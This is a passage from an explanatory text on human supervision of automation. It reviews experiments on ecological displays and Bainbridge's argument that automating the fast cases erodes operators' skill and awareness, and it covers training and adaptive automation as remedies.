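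Better displays may also help people judge a machine's advice. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, asked 16 students and staff at a Dutch university to supervise simulated air traffic. The computer carried out each of its proposals after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it. Some proposals were wrong because an aircraft was reporting a false position. All participants had an ecological display, but for half of them the display also linked each aircraft on the radar to the conflict it was causing.

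The links helped people diagnose the false position in complex traffic (p = 0.046), but not in simple traffic. People with the links did not reject significantly more of the wrong proposals, and in one condition they took longer to answer because they inspected more aircraft. No proposal timed out during the experiment. Some people accepted advice only because doing so let them take manual control of the aircraft afterwards, so their approvals were a poor measure of whether they had noticed the fault.

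Other results are more favourable. Anokhin (2017) reports that ecological displays considerably reduced reaction times and errors in trials at nuclear plants. *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, reports that operators with a redesigned display detected 48% of events before the first alarm, compared with 10% for operators with a traditional one. The article does not call the redesign ecological, and different operators used each display, so differences between the operators may explain some of the gap.

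Together, the experiments support using these displays to help people notice unfamiliar faults, but they do not justify cutting a time limit by any particular amount. In the invented plant, for example, the designer could not assume that a new display would reduce the median from 20 seconds to 14.

### What people lose when the machine takes the fast cases

Bainbridge's main argument in 1983 was that giving urgent decisions to the machine changes the work left to people. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operator also gets less practice. After years of monitoring, someone who was skilled at running a plant by hand may be a beginner again when the automation fails.

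Operators who only monitor also know less about what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge mentioned that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in when an alarm sounds doesn't have time to do this.

Suppose the invented plant has 100 alarms a year, 90 of them from clogged meters. The designer installs software that recognises a clogged meter and cancels the shutdown. The operator now handles ten alarms a year, or about one every five weeks, and most of them require reasoning. The median response time would rise sharply even if nobody had become slower, because the sample would no longer include the quick responses. Lack of practice would also make people slower. The old 60-second countdown, based mostly on responses to clogged meters, would no longer suit the remaining alarms.

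The NRC lists complacency, loss of situation awareness and fading manual skills among the problems that often arise in highly automated systems. Fercho and Newton raise similar concerns about pilots who supervise an automatic take-off, including slow responses to unusual events. Pritchett warns that supervisors may have to take over instantly in situations they rarely practise.

The fastest decisions should still stay automated, because no amount of practice would let a pilot diagnose an engine failure in a tenth of a second. But a designer who compares only the losses during an emergency, as in the take-off example, will miss harm that appears years later in a different one.

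Training can reduce this disadvantage. Bainbridge recommended regular simulator practice, including practice of simple responses that gain time when a fault develops too fast to diagnose but slowly enough for a person to act. She accepted that unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so operators also need to learn general ways of solving problems. She thought the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

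Another remedy is *adaptive automation*, in which control of a task moves between the person and the machine as conditions change. Handing a task back from time to time may keep people's skills and attention up, but Inagaki warns that frequent switching can do harm. In one experiment, a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. Letting people choose when to switch can also cause problems. In another experiment, tired people were less likely to turn the automation on when they should have. If the machine chooses, it has to hand tasks back when there is time to spare, because the person needs time to catch up.
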